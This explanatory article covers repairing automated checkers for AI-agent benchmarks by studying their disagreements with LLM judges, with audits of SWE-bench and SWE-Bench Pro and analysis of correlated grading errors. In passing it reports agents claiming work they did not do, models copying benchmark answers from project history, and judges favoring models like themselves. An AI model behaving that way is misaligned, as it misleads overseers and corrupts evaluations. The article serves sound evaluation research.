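# Repairing automated checkers from their disagreements with AI judges

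## What a checker and a judge are, and how each goes wrong

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by clicking, typing, running commands and editing files. Measuring how often an agent succeeds, or training it on its successes, requires grading its attempts, and thousands of attempts have to be graded automatically. Checkers and judges do most of this grading. A checker is a program that inspects the agent's output, or the state in which the agent left its environment, and returns pass or fail. Papers also call it a verifier, an evaluator, a grader or a script. A judge is a language model that reads a record of the attempt and gives a verdict on it. Checkers have bugs, and a recent method uses a judge to find them.

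*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a checker and a judge each grade the same task. In the photo program darktable, the agent must import three images, create a tag called batch_processed, attach it to all three, and give the images one, three and five stars. The task has ten criteria, each a requirement that a grader can pass or fail separately. Darktable keeps its records in small database files, so the checker queries those and doesn't use the screen. For example, it checks whether the table of tags contains the right name and whether a row links a given image to that tag. The judge instead receives the agent's steps, the screenshots that followed them and the final state, and decides from these whether each criterion holds.

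A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, with its recorded steps and final state. The run in this example took 53 steps. The judge passed all ten criteria, noting among other things that the agent had all three images selected when it created the tag. The checker passed six and failed the four that concerned the tag. The photos did have the tag, but the checker looked up tag names in library.db, and the current version of darktable stores them in data.db. The checker's query crashed because the table it needed was missing, and the checker counted the crash as a fail.

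Failing correct work is a false rejection, and passing incorrect work is a false acceptance. A false rejection makes an agent look worse than it is and, if the verdict is used in training, punishes the agent for doing the task correctly. A false acceptance inflates the agent's score and, in training, rewards the mistake. False acceptances are probably harder to notice, because people tend to investigate failures but not passes.

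### Measuring agreement

To say how well two graders agree, the obvious number is the share of cases on which they give the same verdict. That number flatters them. Two graders who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always, whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, use it to compare machine-written checkers with official ones. For a checker and a judge it reads

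$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_C\,p_J + (1 - p_C)(1 - p_J),$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two verdicts match, and $p_C$ and $p_J$ are the shares that the checker and the judge pass. Suppose both grade the same 100 criteria:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checker passes | 65 | 5 |
| Checker fails | 15 | 15 |

The checker and the judge agree on 80 of the 100 criteria, so $p_o = 0.80$. The checker passes 70 and the judge passes 80, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.62$. Kappa is $0.18 / 0.38$, or about 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. A broken checker that passed everything would also match this judge on 80 criteria, but its kappa would be 0. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each grader passed half of them, the same 80% agreement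 would give 0.60. Kappa measures only agreement, so two graders with the same bug can score 1.

### The faults of checkers

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that checkers are fast, cheap and reproducible. A well-built checker always returns the same verdict on the same final state, and anyone who doubts the verdict can read the code. But a checker tests only what its author thought to test.

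Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, measured how much slips through. They took programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Piling on more tests of the same kind helps less than one would hope, because similar tests catch similar mistakes. By their approximation, $n$ tests whose detections have an average correlation $\rho$ are worth only

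$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. At $\rho = 0.1$ this never exceeds ten, however many tests someone generates. If each test has a 20% chance of exposing a given bug, ten independent ones catch it about 89% of the time, and that is the ceiling.

Some requirements barely show up in anything a program can read. In the diagram editor Draw.io, a checker can confirm that two boxes and a connector exist, but Wei and colleagues found it hard to confirm from the file that the arrow visibly joins the right two boxes. They excluded 17 tasks with such criteria from their benchmark.

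The other fault of checkers is rigidity. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, the checker marked 96.12 as wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Anthropic also found ambiguous task texts and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After fixes, and with a less restrictive program around the model, the score rose to 95%, though it is unclear how much of the increase came from the fixes alone. The same article describes tasks from the evaluation group METR that told agents to reach a stated score, while the checker required them to exceed it, so it failed models that followed the instruction and gave better results to models that ignored it.

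### The faults of judges

A judge is much less brittle than a checker. It can accept 96.12, or a route to the goal that no test author foresaw, and it doesn't depend on which file darktable keeps its tags in. But its verdict can change from one call to the next and with the wording of the prompt. Anthropic advises developers to calibrate judges against human experts and to let a judge answer "Unknown" when there isn't enough evidence.

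Thin evidence is the more serious problem, because careful prompting can't supply what the record leaves out. Wei and colleagues describe a spreadsheet task that asks for "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells. The agent typed both words into one cell. In a screenshot the sheet looks about right, especially if the grid lines are faint, but a program that reads the workbook detects the error at once. Terminal work is even harder to judge from a screenshot, which captures only one scroll position, and the decisive error message may be above it. In long runs, the judge must also choose which steps to examine. The judge in *OpenComputer* first picks the few steps most likely to bear on each criterion, then scores from their screenshots, fetching more if it thinks it needs them. It can miss a mistake at a step it never picks.

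A judge also reads what the agent wrote about its own work. An agent can say it has canceled a booking without canceling it, and as Zhang and colleagues note, only the database shows the difference. Their checkers therefore rely on the recorded state rather than the conversation when both bear on a requirement. Wei and colleagues likewise use the judge for debugging and the checkers for final scores. The checkers matched human verdicts more often than the judge did.

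### How often published checkers are wrong: SWE-bench

The history of SWE-bench suggests that even a serious benchmark can be released with bugs like darktable's. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives an agent a bug report from an open-source Python project and asks for a patch, a change to the code that resolves the report. The checker consists of unit tests that the agent never sees, which are short programs that call a piece of code and compare the result with an expected one. Some of these tests fail before the bug is fixed and must pass afterwards. Others already passed and must still pass, to show that the patch broke nothing.

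The project's developers wrote these tests for their own fix, so the tests can reject other valid fixes. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. In one case, a user of the library scikit-learn had asked why a function ignored one of its arguments. The test required a deprecation warning in the exact words that the maintainers had chosen in a later discussion, which the agent could not read. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for this or other faults and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The 61.1% may err on the high side, because the most severe of the three opinions decided each case, and OpenAI thought the filter was probably overzealous.

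The reviewers had rated whether the tests rejected valid work. For tests that accepted wrong work they had no matching scale, only a free-text box for other problems, so it is not very surprising that false acceptances survived. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for them. They had a language model write additional tests, ran the developers' fix and the agents' patches on these, and examined by hand the cases where the two behaved differently. The original tests were too weak in 26 of the 500 tasks. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The only test used data with missing values in both x and y, and one agent's patch passed it but raised an error when only x had a missing value.

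Yu and colleagues also found a bug in the code that reads test results from a log. When an entry ran over two lines, this code could read a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Their corrected version changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In a task from the code-analysis tool pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation that the task text never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function any other name fails on import. Because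 OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model struggled with, 59.4% is a poor estimate of the fault rate across the whole benchmark. Still, the faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full set, and three reviewers had already cleared each task in that set. The sample also leans toward false rejections, because models rarely fail a task whose tests are too easy to pass. Models had also memorized some of the published solutions. OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

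OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than half a year after making it, following an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reported that an automated filter used the task texts, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as suspicious. Two reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and searched the code, and a researcher made the final decision; this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher.

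OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Some tests require details the task never specified. Some task descriptions leave out requirements the hidden tests enforce. Some tests cover too little, so incomplete fixes pass, and some task descriptions mislead the agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description asked for one space and the hidden test required two.

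The two reviews differed most over tests that cover too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. So an automated audit may be considerably better at spotting false rejections than false acceptances. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which argued against switching to the benchmark, had made a similar complaint that task texts often listed implementation details that no test checked.

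The leaderboard is further evidence of this. If every broken task rejected correct work, no model could score much above 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, but the best had reached 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses at unstated details, or cheating. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied the answer from the project's history. According to Zhang and colleagues, the benchmarks Terminal-Bench and τ-bench went through the same cycle of release, outside audit and repair.

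### Using one grader to debug the other

These audits took a great deal of expert time, and a developer with a thousand new checkers cannot hire five engineers for each. Wei and colleagues propose a loop that uses a judge instead. It stores a run, has the checker and the judge grade it on each criterion, and compares their verdicts. The two tend to fail for different reasons, so a bug in one will often leave the other unaffected. For example, a checker may fail because someone named the wrong file, while a judge may fail because a screenshot cut off the error message. If they disagree about a clearly stated criterion, one of them has to be wrong, and the next step is to work out which. If it is the checker, a coding model edits the program and runs it again on the same stored state. On the darktable run, all four disagreements came from one wrong assumption about where the tags were.

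## Collecting disagreements and what they can reveal

The darktable run exposed a bug only because the task involved a tag. To find a checker's other bugs, a developer needs many runs and a way to compare verdicts that ensures any difference comes from the graders, not the agent.

### The comparison procedure

The developer first freezes the runs by keeping the stored steps and final states unchanged while repairing the checker. Otherwise the agent would have to run again after every repair, and a verdict might change only because the agent had acted differently. The stored state must include everything the checker reads, such as darktable's database files.

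The checker and the judge then grade the same list of criteria on the same final state, and neither receives the other's verdicts. A judge that is told the checker failed a criterion may be biased toward failing it too. Studies that compare judges with people also withhold information that could bias the grading. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark on which agents write programs that scan source code for bugs, three annotators labeled each item without seeing the judge's labels or the name of the model behind the work. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), another agent benchmark, the judge receives the task, the output, a log of what changed and one criterion at a time, but not the agent's steps. Gemini 3 Flash was both the judge and one of the models tested, and hiding the steps makes it harder for the model to favor its own work. A judge that works from screenshots needs the steps, but the agent's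 identity can still be hidden.

Next, the developer compares the verdicts criterion by criterion, because whole-run verdicts can hide disagreements. If the checker wrongly fails the tag and the judge wrongly fails the star rating, both fail the run and appear to agree. Agreement rates also differ between criteria and whole runs. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) graded simulated phone calls to an electric utility with a checker and with a judge. The verdicts matched on 99.1% of 744 individual checks, but on only 85 of 88 whole calls, or 97%, because a single failed check fails the call.

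Each criterion now falls into one of four cells, as in the earlier table of 100 criteria. In that table, the 15 criteria that only the checker failed may be false rejections by the checker, and the five that only the judge failed may be false acceptances. Developers should keep the two counts separate, since a single agreement figure combines them. *CheckerBench* includes all four cells for each of its comparisons between judge and humans. In one comparison, the labels matched on 89 of 100 items. Of the other 11, seven were marked positive only by the judge and four only by the humans.

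It also helps to make a separate table for each application or type of criterion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined notes describing code changes that six people had rated from 0 to 4. On nearly half of the notes, the ratings spread over two points or more, which the overall agreement score didn't reveal. The paper also found that studying only the disputed items can mislead. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat human raters on the code summaries that people disputed most, but so did an ordinary human rater substituted for it. Disagreements are therefore useful for finding bugs, but they are a poor sample for estimating how accurate either grader is.

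### Choosing the runs

A run can expose a fault in the checker only if the run's final state triggers that fault. A checker can falsely reject only correct work and falsely accept only incorrect work, so the mix of correct and incorrect runs determines which kind of bug will appear.

Easy tasks help reveal false rejections, because when nearly all the work is correct, a fail from the checker is easy to spot. Wei and colleagues use about 15 easy-to-medium tasks for each application, which they expect a strong agent to solve. But these runs contain so few mistakes that a checker that accepted everything would appear accurate. Agents make more mistakes on hard tasks, often plausible ones. Hard tasks also lead to long runs, on which the judge is more likely to miss something, so more of the disagreements will come from the judge's errors.

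*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to test a checker on only correct work or only wrong work. Four models wrote test suites from a specification alone, and the researchers ran these suites on a correct human implementation and on wrong ones. The suites by Anthropic's Fable 5 passed the correct implementation in 56% of cases, the best rate of the four, but rejected only 13% of the wrong ones. Those by GLM-5.2 passed the correct implementation in 42% of cases and rejected 84% of the wrong ones. A developer who tested only on correct work would have picked Fable 5's suites, while one who tested only on wrong work would have picked GLM-5.2's. The 13% is a rough figure because it comes from only seven code repositories.

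*AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, keeps up to three successful and three failed runs from several models for each task in one of its domains. For desktop tasks, where successful runs tend to be shorter, it includes some long successes and short failures so that judges can't infer the outcome from length. A developer who doesn't yet trust their checker can't sort runs into successes and failures as confidently, but can use weaker agents as an easy source of incorrect work.

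Using several agents also tests whether the checker is too rigid, because different agents are more likely to reach the goal by different routes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, scored the similarity of programs for the same problem from 0 to 1. For C++, pairs of programs averaged 0.76 when the same model wrote both and 0.55 when different models did. Ten runs by one agent will therefore probably contain fewer distinct solutions than one run by each of ten agents. Even a varied set of models won't make every kind of mistake. Ma and colleagues found that tests written by language models tend to catch the errors that models make and miss typical human ones, such as integer overflow. This matters less for a checker that will only grade AI agents, but future agents may make mistakes that current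 ones don't.

The starting states need variety too. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that need repair because a software upgrade has changed some behavior, often without raising an error. Testing every stated requirement on typical inputs still let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, which the researchers wrote from the upgrade's release note, cut this to 6.5%. Similarly, if no darktable task starts with a tagged photo, no run can show whether the checker detects an agent deleting a tag.

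### What the disagreement rate shows

Suppose the checker is wrong on a share $c$ of all verdicts, the judge on a share $j$, and both at once on a share $r$. A verdict is either pass or fail, so if both graders are wrong about a criterion, they have given the same verdict. This is a shared error, and no disagreement shows. The graders disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The checker alone is wrong on $c - r$ of the verdicts and the judge alone on $j - r$, so the disagreement rate is

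$$d = (c - r) + (j - r) = c + j - 2r.$$

For 1,000 verdicts with $c = 10\%$ and $j = 15\%$, $r$ is $0.10 \times 0.15 = 1.5\%$ if the errors are independent. If the graders tend to go wrong on the same criteria, $r$ is larger, for example 6%.

| | Independent errors ($r$ = 1.5%) | Overlapping errors ($r$ = 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 810 |
| Only the checker wrong | 85 | 40 |
| Only the judge wrong | 135 | 90 |
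| Both wrong (hidden) | 15 | 60 |
| **Disagreements** | **220** | **130** |

Each grader is equally accurate in both columns, but when their errors overlap, the disagreements fall from 220 to 130 and the hidden errors rise from 15 to 60. Two much better graders, with independent error rates of 6% and 8%, would also disagree on about 130 verdicts but would share only about five errors. Someone who sees only the 130 disagreements can't tell these situations apart, and less disagreement can mean worse grading.

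The disagreement rate gives a minimum for the number of errors. With 220 disagreements, at least one of the graders must be wrong on 110 or more verdicts. The rate doesn't give a maximum, because two graders that made identical mistakes would never disagree.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split shared error into a part due to chance and a part due to correlation. They applied the formula to false statements that two models both accept, but it holds for any two graders:

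$$r = c\,j + \rho\sqrt{c(1-c)}\sqrt{j(1-j)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two graders' errors. In the example, $r = 6\%$ corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42.

The verdicts alone don't reveal $r$, but people can estimate it by labeling a sample of the cases on which the graders agree. Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check that needs no labels. They ask two models about a statement and, separately, about its opposite, for instance whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors this way, depending on the dataset. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

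### When repairs make the checker worse

If a coding model repairs the checker until it matches the judge on all 1,000 verdicts, then in the independent case it corrects 85 wrong verdicts, spoils 135 right ones and leaves the 15 shared errors in place. The checker's error rate rises from 10% to the judge's 15%. Matching the judge everywhere helps only if the judge is more accurate than the checker, and often it isn't. When Meyer and colleagues reviewed the disagreements between their checker and two judge models, the judges had been right seven times and the checker eight, so copying the judges would not have made the checker more accurate.

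So each disagreement needs an attribution, a decision about what caused it. Let $a$ be the share of disagreements in which the attribution blames the right grader, and suppose the developer changes the checker's verdict whenever the attribution blames the checker. A correct attribution then always leaves the checker with the right verdict, and a mistaken one always leaves it with the wrong one. The checker's new error rate is

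$$c' = r + (1 - a)\,d.$$

In the independent case the checker improves only if $15 + 220(1-a)$ is below 100, which requires $a$ to be above about 61%. In general, the break-even point is

$$a^* = \frac{j - r}{c + j - 2r},$$

the share of disagreements in which the judge is at fault. This makes sense, because someone who blamed the judge every time would be right exactly that often and would never touch the checker. Attribution has to do better than that to be worth anything. With overlapping errors the break-even point is higher, at 69%.

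| Attributions that are correct | Checker errors left, independent case | Checker errors left, overlapping case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | 125 |
| 70% | 81 | 99 |
| 80% | 59 | 86 |
| 90% | 37 | 73 |
| 100% | 15 | 60 |

Even perfect attribution can't remove the errors that the checker and the judge share, because those errors never produce a disagreement. Always blaming the checker is also a poor rule in practice. Of the 159 runs with a disagreement, Wei and colleagues traced the disagreement to the checker in only 76.

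The calculation assumes that every criterion has one correct verdict and that one of the two graders is wrong in each disagreement. These assumptions fail when the task text is ambiguous or the environment is broken. The calculation also treats a false acceptance as no worse than a false rejection and assumes that a repair changes only the disputed verdict, which is rarely true of real repairs. Correcting one file name in darktable's checker fixes four verdicts, and a bad edit to shared code can break verdicts on which the graders had agreed. The 61% is therefore a rough guide to how good attribution has to be, and developers should recompute it with error rates measured on their own criteria.

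### How often models make the same mistakes

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because the judge, the agent and the repairer are all language models, and a language model has often written the checker too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

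In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine judges grade the answers of 39 models. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. These two studies used exam questions, and the models they tested are now old.

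Several 2026 studies estimate the correlation between errors directly. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports it for 21 judge configurations that checked product data, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports it for 17 models that answer questions about images, a task closer to judging screenshots. Gorbett and colleagues measured it for 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, taking the verdicts from the models' internal activations.

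| | Same model family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The 0.42 in the overlapping case is well within this range. In that case, disagreement exposes 40 of the checker's 100 errors. Gorbett and colleagues found almost the same share, about 40%, for the more accurate model's errors. However, none of these studies compared a judge with a program. A checker that queries a database and a judge that looks at screenshots may well have less in common than two language models do.

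Adding more judges costs more and yields little new information. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula given earlier for redundant tests, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous answers were right 91% of the time. Asking the same judge twice helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined numerical estimates and found an error correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model, compared with 0.59 between answers from two different models.

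Shared errors seem to cluster where the instructions are hard or ambiguous. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 programs from one specification and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Others went wrong on an ambiguous definition of an angle. Changing the agent or the programming language didn't solve the problem. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs by different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found that failures coincided more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs.

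Graders that read the same record can also make the same errors, even if they have nothing else in common. Meyer and colleagues audited their judge's verdicts and found that some of the mistakes came from logs with missing results or events in the wrong order. A checker that relied on the same logs could easily make the same mistakes.

These problems are most worrying when one model family acts as agent, judge and repairer. Suppose a task says to move a meeting to "next Friday", meaning Friday of next week, and the family tends to read this as the coming Friday. If a model from the family also wrote the checker, the agent, judge and checker all use the wrong date, so no disagreement appears. If the checker has the right date, it fails the run and the judge passes it. The repairer then reads the task text as the judge did and changes the checker's date, which removes the disagreement by making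 a correct checker wrong. Human review doesn't fully remove this dependence. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 5 proposed the agents' actions, the training targets and the test labels, and the paper notes that neither the executable checks nor the human review established that the labels were independent of Sonnet 5.

Switching to a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation without reliably lowering shared error, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one way of reading the verdicts and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. About half of the shared error came from the $c\,j$ term in the formula for $r$. That term depends only on the graders' accuracy, so a more independent judge may be no improvement if it makes more mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the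 Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear family effect.

Chen and colleagues found that a model's own tests were no worse at catching its wrong repairs than tests by other models, and that the strongest model wrote the best tests. That comparison covers only 21 tasks, and the models chose only the test inputs. The expected outputs came from running the old program, so a model could not write its own misreading into them. A developer choosing a judge should probably look first for accuracy on criteria that people have labeled, and second for a different model family.

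## Deciding which side is wrong

In the earlier example with independent errors, repairs helped only if more than about 61% of attributions were correct. Reaching that rate requires direct evidence about the disputed criterion, because the two verdicts alone don't show which grader is wrong.

### A working list of causes

Most disagreements come down to one of five causes.

| Cause | Evidence that identifies it | Action |
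|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | A crash, timeout or missing package stops the grading, or the reference solution fails too | Fix the environment and grade the frozen run again; discard the run if the fault affected the agent |
| Ambiguous task text | People who read only the task text disagree about what it requires | Rewrite the text and run the agent again, or drop the criterion |
| Judge error | The stored state or the logs contradict the judge | Leave the checker alone; fix the judge's input, instructions or recorded verdict |
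| Checker bug | The stored state or the logs contradict the checker | Repair the checker and run it on all frozen runs |
| Valid alternative route | The work meets the task text but differs from the reference solution | Widen the set of solutions the checker accepts |

A checker that rejects a valid alternative route also has a bug. This case has its own row because the repair makes the checker accept more, and it is easy to make it accept too much.

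Checking the possible causes in a fixed order helps. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which one AI agent builds another to handle customer support, does this for every failed check. Its rules check for infrastructure faults, such as a sandbox timeout or an error in the checker, before attributing the failure to one of the agents. For a loop with a judge, the order in the table works well because a crashed test gives no evidence about anything else and an ambiguous criterion has no correct verdict. But a fixed order finds only one cause per case, and many failures are chains of several faults, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. The developer should therefore grade the run again after each fix to see whether the disagreement is gone.

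*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends differential testing, which means running the same work again with one component changed. Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Cycle*, compared a judge with test scripts on 489 software tasks, and some of their cases show how this works. In a task from Google's Gson library, the script reported a failure because it used a variant of the build tool Maven that timed out while starting up. All ten tests passed under standard Maven. The agent's work was the same both times, so the fault was in the environment. In tasks from the search library Apache Lucene, all 108 tests passed, but a checker bug kept the script from reading the results, because it expected Maven's format and the results came from another build tool. These two faults and the darktable bug would be easier to spot if the checker logged crashes and unreadable output separately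 from ordinary fails.

The same paper gives a clear example of a valid alternative route. A task from the access-management project Teleport required two configuration names. The reference solution wrote them out in several files, while the agent defined each name once and referred to it elsewhere. The agent's solution passed all 13 tests, but the script gave it zero because it changed a different set of files than expected.

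Ambiguity is harder to establish, because each grader may have followed a reasonable reading of the task. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, ask whether an agent may book a table through OpenTable when the user mentioned Resy. They grade by the user's main intention, so they would usually allow it, but a checker that looks for a Resy booking would reject it. Only the task's author can settle this, however closely a developer inspects the final state. Two people who independently graded the outcomes of web runs for the study disagreed on about a fifth of them. Some of those disagreements were surely mistakes, but developers can expect a fair number of criteria to have no obvious answer.

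### When the judge is at fault

Wei and colleagues discard a disagreement when they find that the agent really failed, since the checker needs no repair. Such cases are still worth keeping because the judge will grade other runs and may repeat its mistake. The right fix depends on how the judge went wrong.

Sometimes the judge reasons correctly but the software around it records the wrong verdict. In a task from *AJ-Bench*, the agent had to find a certain mathematics paper and rename it answer.html. It read 51 files and renamed none. The judge searched for answer.html, found nothing and wrote that the agent hadn't created the file, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. The judge may have run out of tokens before giving its final verdict, or the software may have picked up an earlier one. A developer who read only the verdict would have looked for a bug in the checker.

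The judge may also give a different verdict when it is run again on the same work. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave the judge used at the data company Scale AI three identical copies of one file. It scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175 out of 1, while a checker gave all three the same score. It is therefore worth running the judge a few times on a disputed criterion before investigating further. If the verdict keeps changing, the judge's disagreement with the checker isn't enough reason to send the criterion to the repairer. Shi and colleagues use programs for criteria that need exactly reproducible verdicts, such as counts and file formats, and the judge for subjective ones.

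Repeating the judgment doesn't help when the judge doesn't receive the evidence. Shi and colleagues also had their judge grade the reference solution for a financial memo, which scored 0.5 when it should have scored close to 1. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but dropped the charts. The judge still passed the criteria about the charts, even though its output said that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". Once a vision model processed the charts, the reference solution scored 0.98. The improved judge also detected that one agent had drawn a loss as a gain, and that agent's score fell to 0.35.

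Developers can catch this early by having the judge grade the reference solution before the loop starts and reading its reasons as well as its score. If they discover the problem later, they should regrade all the frozen runs, because a judge that passes what it can't see will also have passed criteria that the checker wrongly passed, and those errors never appeared as disagreements.

Other judge errors come from the list of criteria. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often add requirements that aren't in the task. In one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville on the events site Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. The model's list also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, and the agent failed with five points out of nine. With a list limited to the task's stated requirements, the same run earned five out of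 six and passed. They also separated writing the criteria from scoring them, because a model that did both at once tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. In a repair loop, someone should finalize the list from the task text alone, before either grader receives a run.

Finally, the judge may not know enough. Another *AJ-Bench* task asked for a bug fix in VoteNet, a program that detects objects in 3D scans. The agent made an irrelevant change, and the judge read the whole file without finding the real bug. Such a case needs a stronger judge or a person. If the judge keeps failing on one type of criterion, the developer should stop using its verdicts for that type. Rewording the prompt until the judge agrees with the checker is a bad idea, because it removes the disagreement even if the checker is wrong.

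### Two comparisons with opposite results

Wei and colleagues had people grade completed runs of 120 tasks and compared their verdicts with those of the final checker and the judge. The checker matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual criteria, where the checker matched people on 97.3% and the judge on 92.2%. By contrast, Guan and colleagues' annotators examined 371 disagreements between the judge and the test scripts, and sided with the judge in 366, with the script in two and with neither in three.

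| | Wei and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 120 runs, disputed or not | 371 disagreements |
| Checker right | 113 (94%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Judge right | 95 (79%) | 366 (98.6%) |
| What the checker used | The application's stored state | Test results in a fixed format |
| What the judge used | The agent's steps and selected screenshots | Code, logs, the reference solution and its own tests |

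These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first study counts all runs and *SWE-Cycle* counts only disputed ones. In the first study, the checker was wrong on seven tasks and the judge on 25. If they were never wrong on the same task, they disagreed on 32 tasks, and the checker was right on 25 of those, or 78%. Any overlap in their errors would raise that share, up to 100% if the judge was also wrong on all seven of the checker's errors. In *SWE-Cycle*, the checker was right in only 0.5% of disagreements, so the difference in counting can't explain the gap.

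Which side was wrong depended largely on what each grader could see. On the desktop tasks, the checker read the stored values, while the judge had to guess them from screenshots. In *SWE-Cycle*, the judge had the better view because it worked in the same container as the agent, where it could read the code and logs, run tests and write new ones. For example, one agent's fix for the web framework Django made named tuples work but broke ordinary lists. The checking script looked only at the tests for the reported bug and passed the fix. The judge ran the full set of tests and found five new failures.

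The judge also had the reference solution, which helped a lot. When Guan and colleagues took it away, the average score the judge gave code in the end-to-end tasks rose from 64.3% to 82.7%. Nearly all of the increase came from more generous reviews of the code, while the scores from running it hardly changed. A judge with only the task text and the agent's patch would probably do much worse against the scripts.

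The choice of cases also matters. Wei and colleagues tested checkers that had already been through their repair loop, and they excluded tasks with criteria that a program couldn't verify. Guan and colleagues compared their judge with unrepaired scripts, some of which stopped working in environments that the agents had set up. One such fault can produce many disagreements. A missing or corrupted file in a package folder stopped the tests in about 178 cases, while the judge gave credit based on reading the agent's work. According to the table of causes, most of those runs should have been regraded in a working environment and not counted in favor of either side.

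Guan and colleagues sorted 3,267 disagreements by cause and attributed 36% to scripts that were too strict, 33% to breakdowns in the grading and 27% to scripts that were too lenient. It is unclear how the 371 relate to this total, since the paper describes them as a sample in one place and as all the disagreements in another. Some of the supposed script errors are only differences in scoring scale. In a task from the spreadsheet library PHPSpreadsheet, the agent made only part of the required fix, and the script gave it 0 while the judge gave it 0.25. The paper lists this under excessive strictness, although a fail was correct for a checker that has to return pass or fail.

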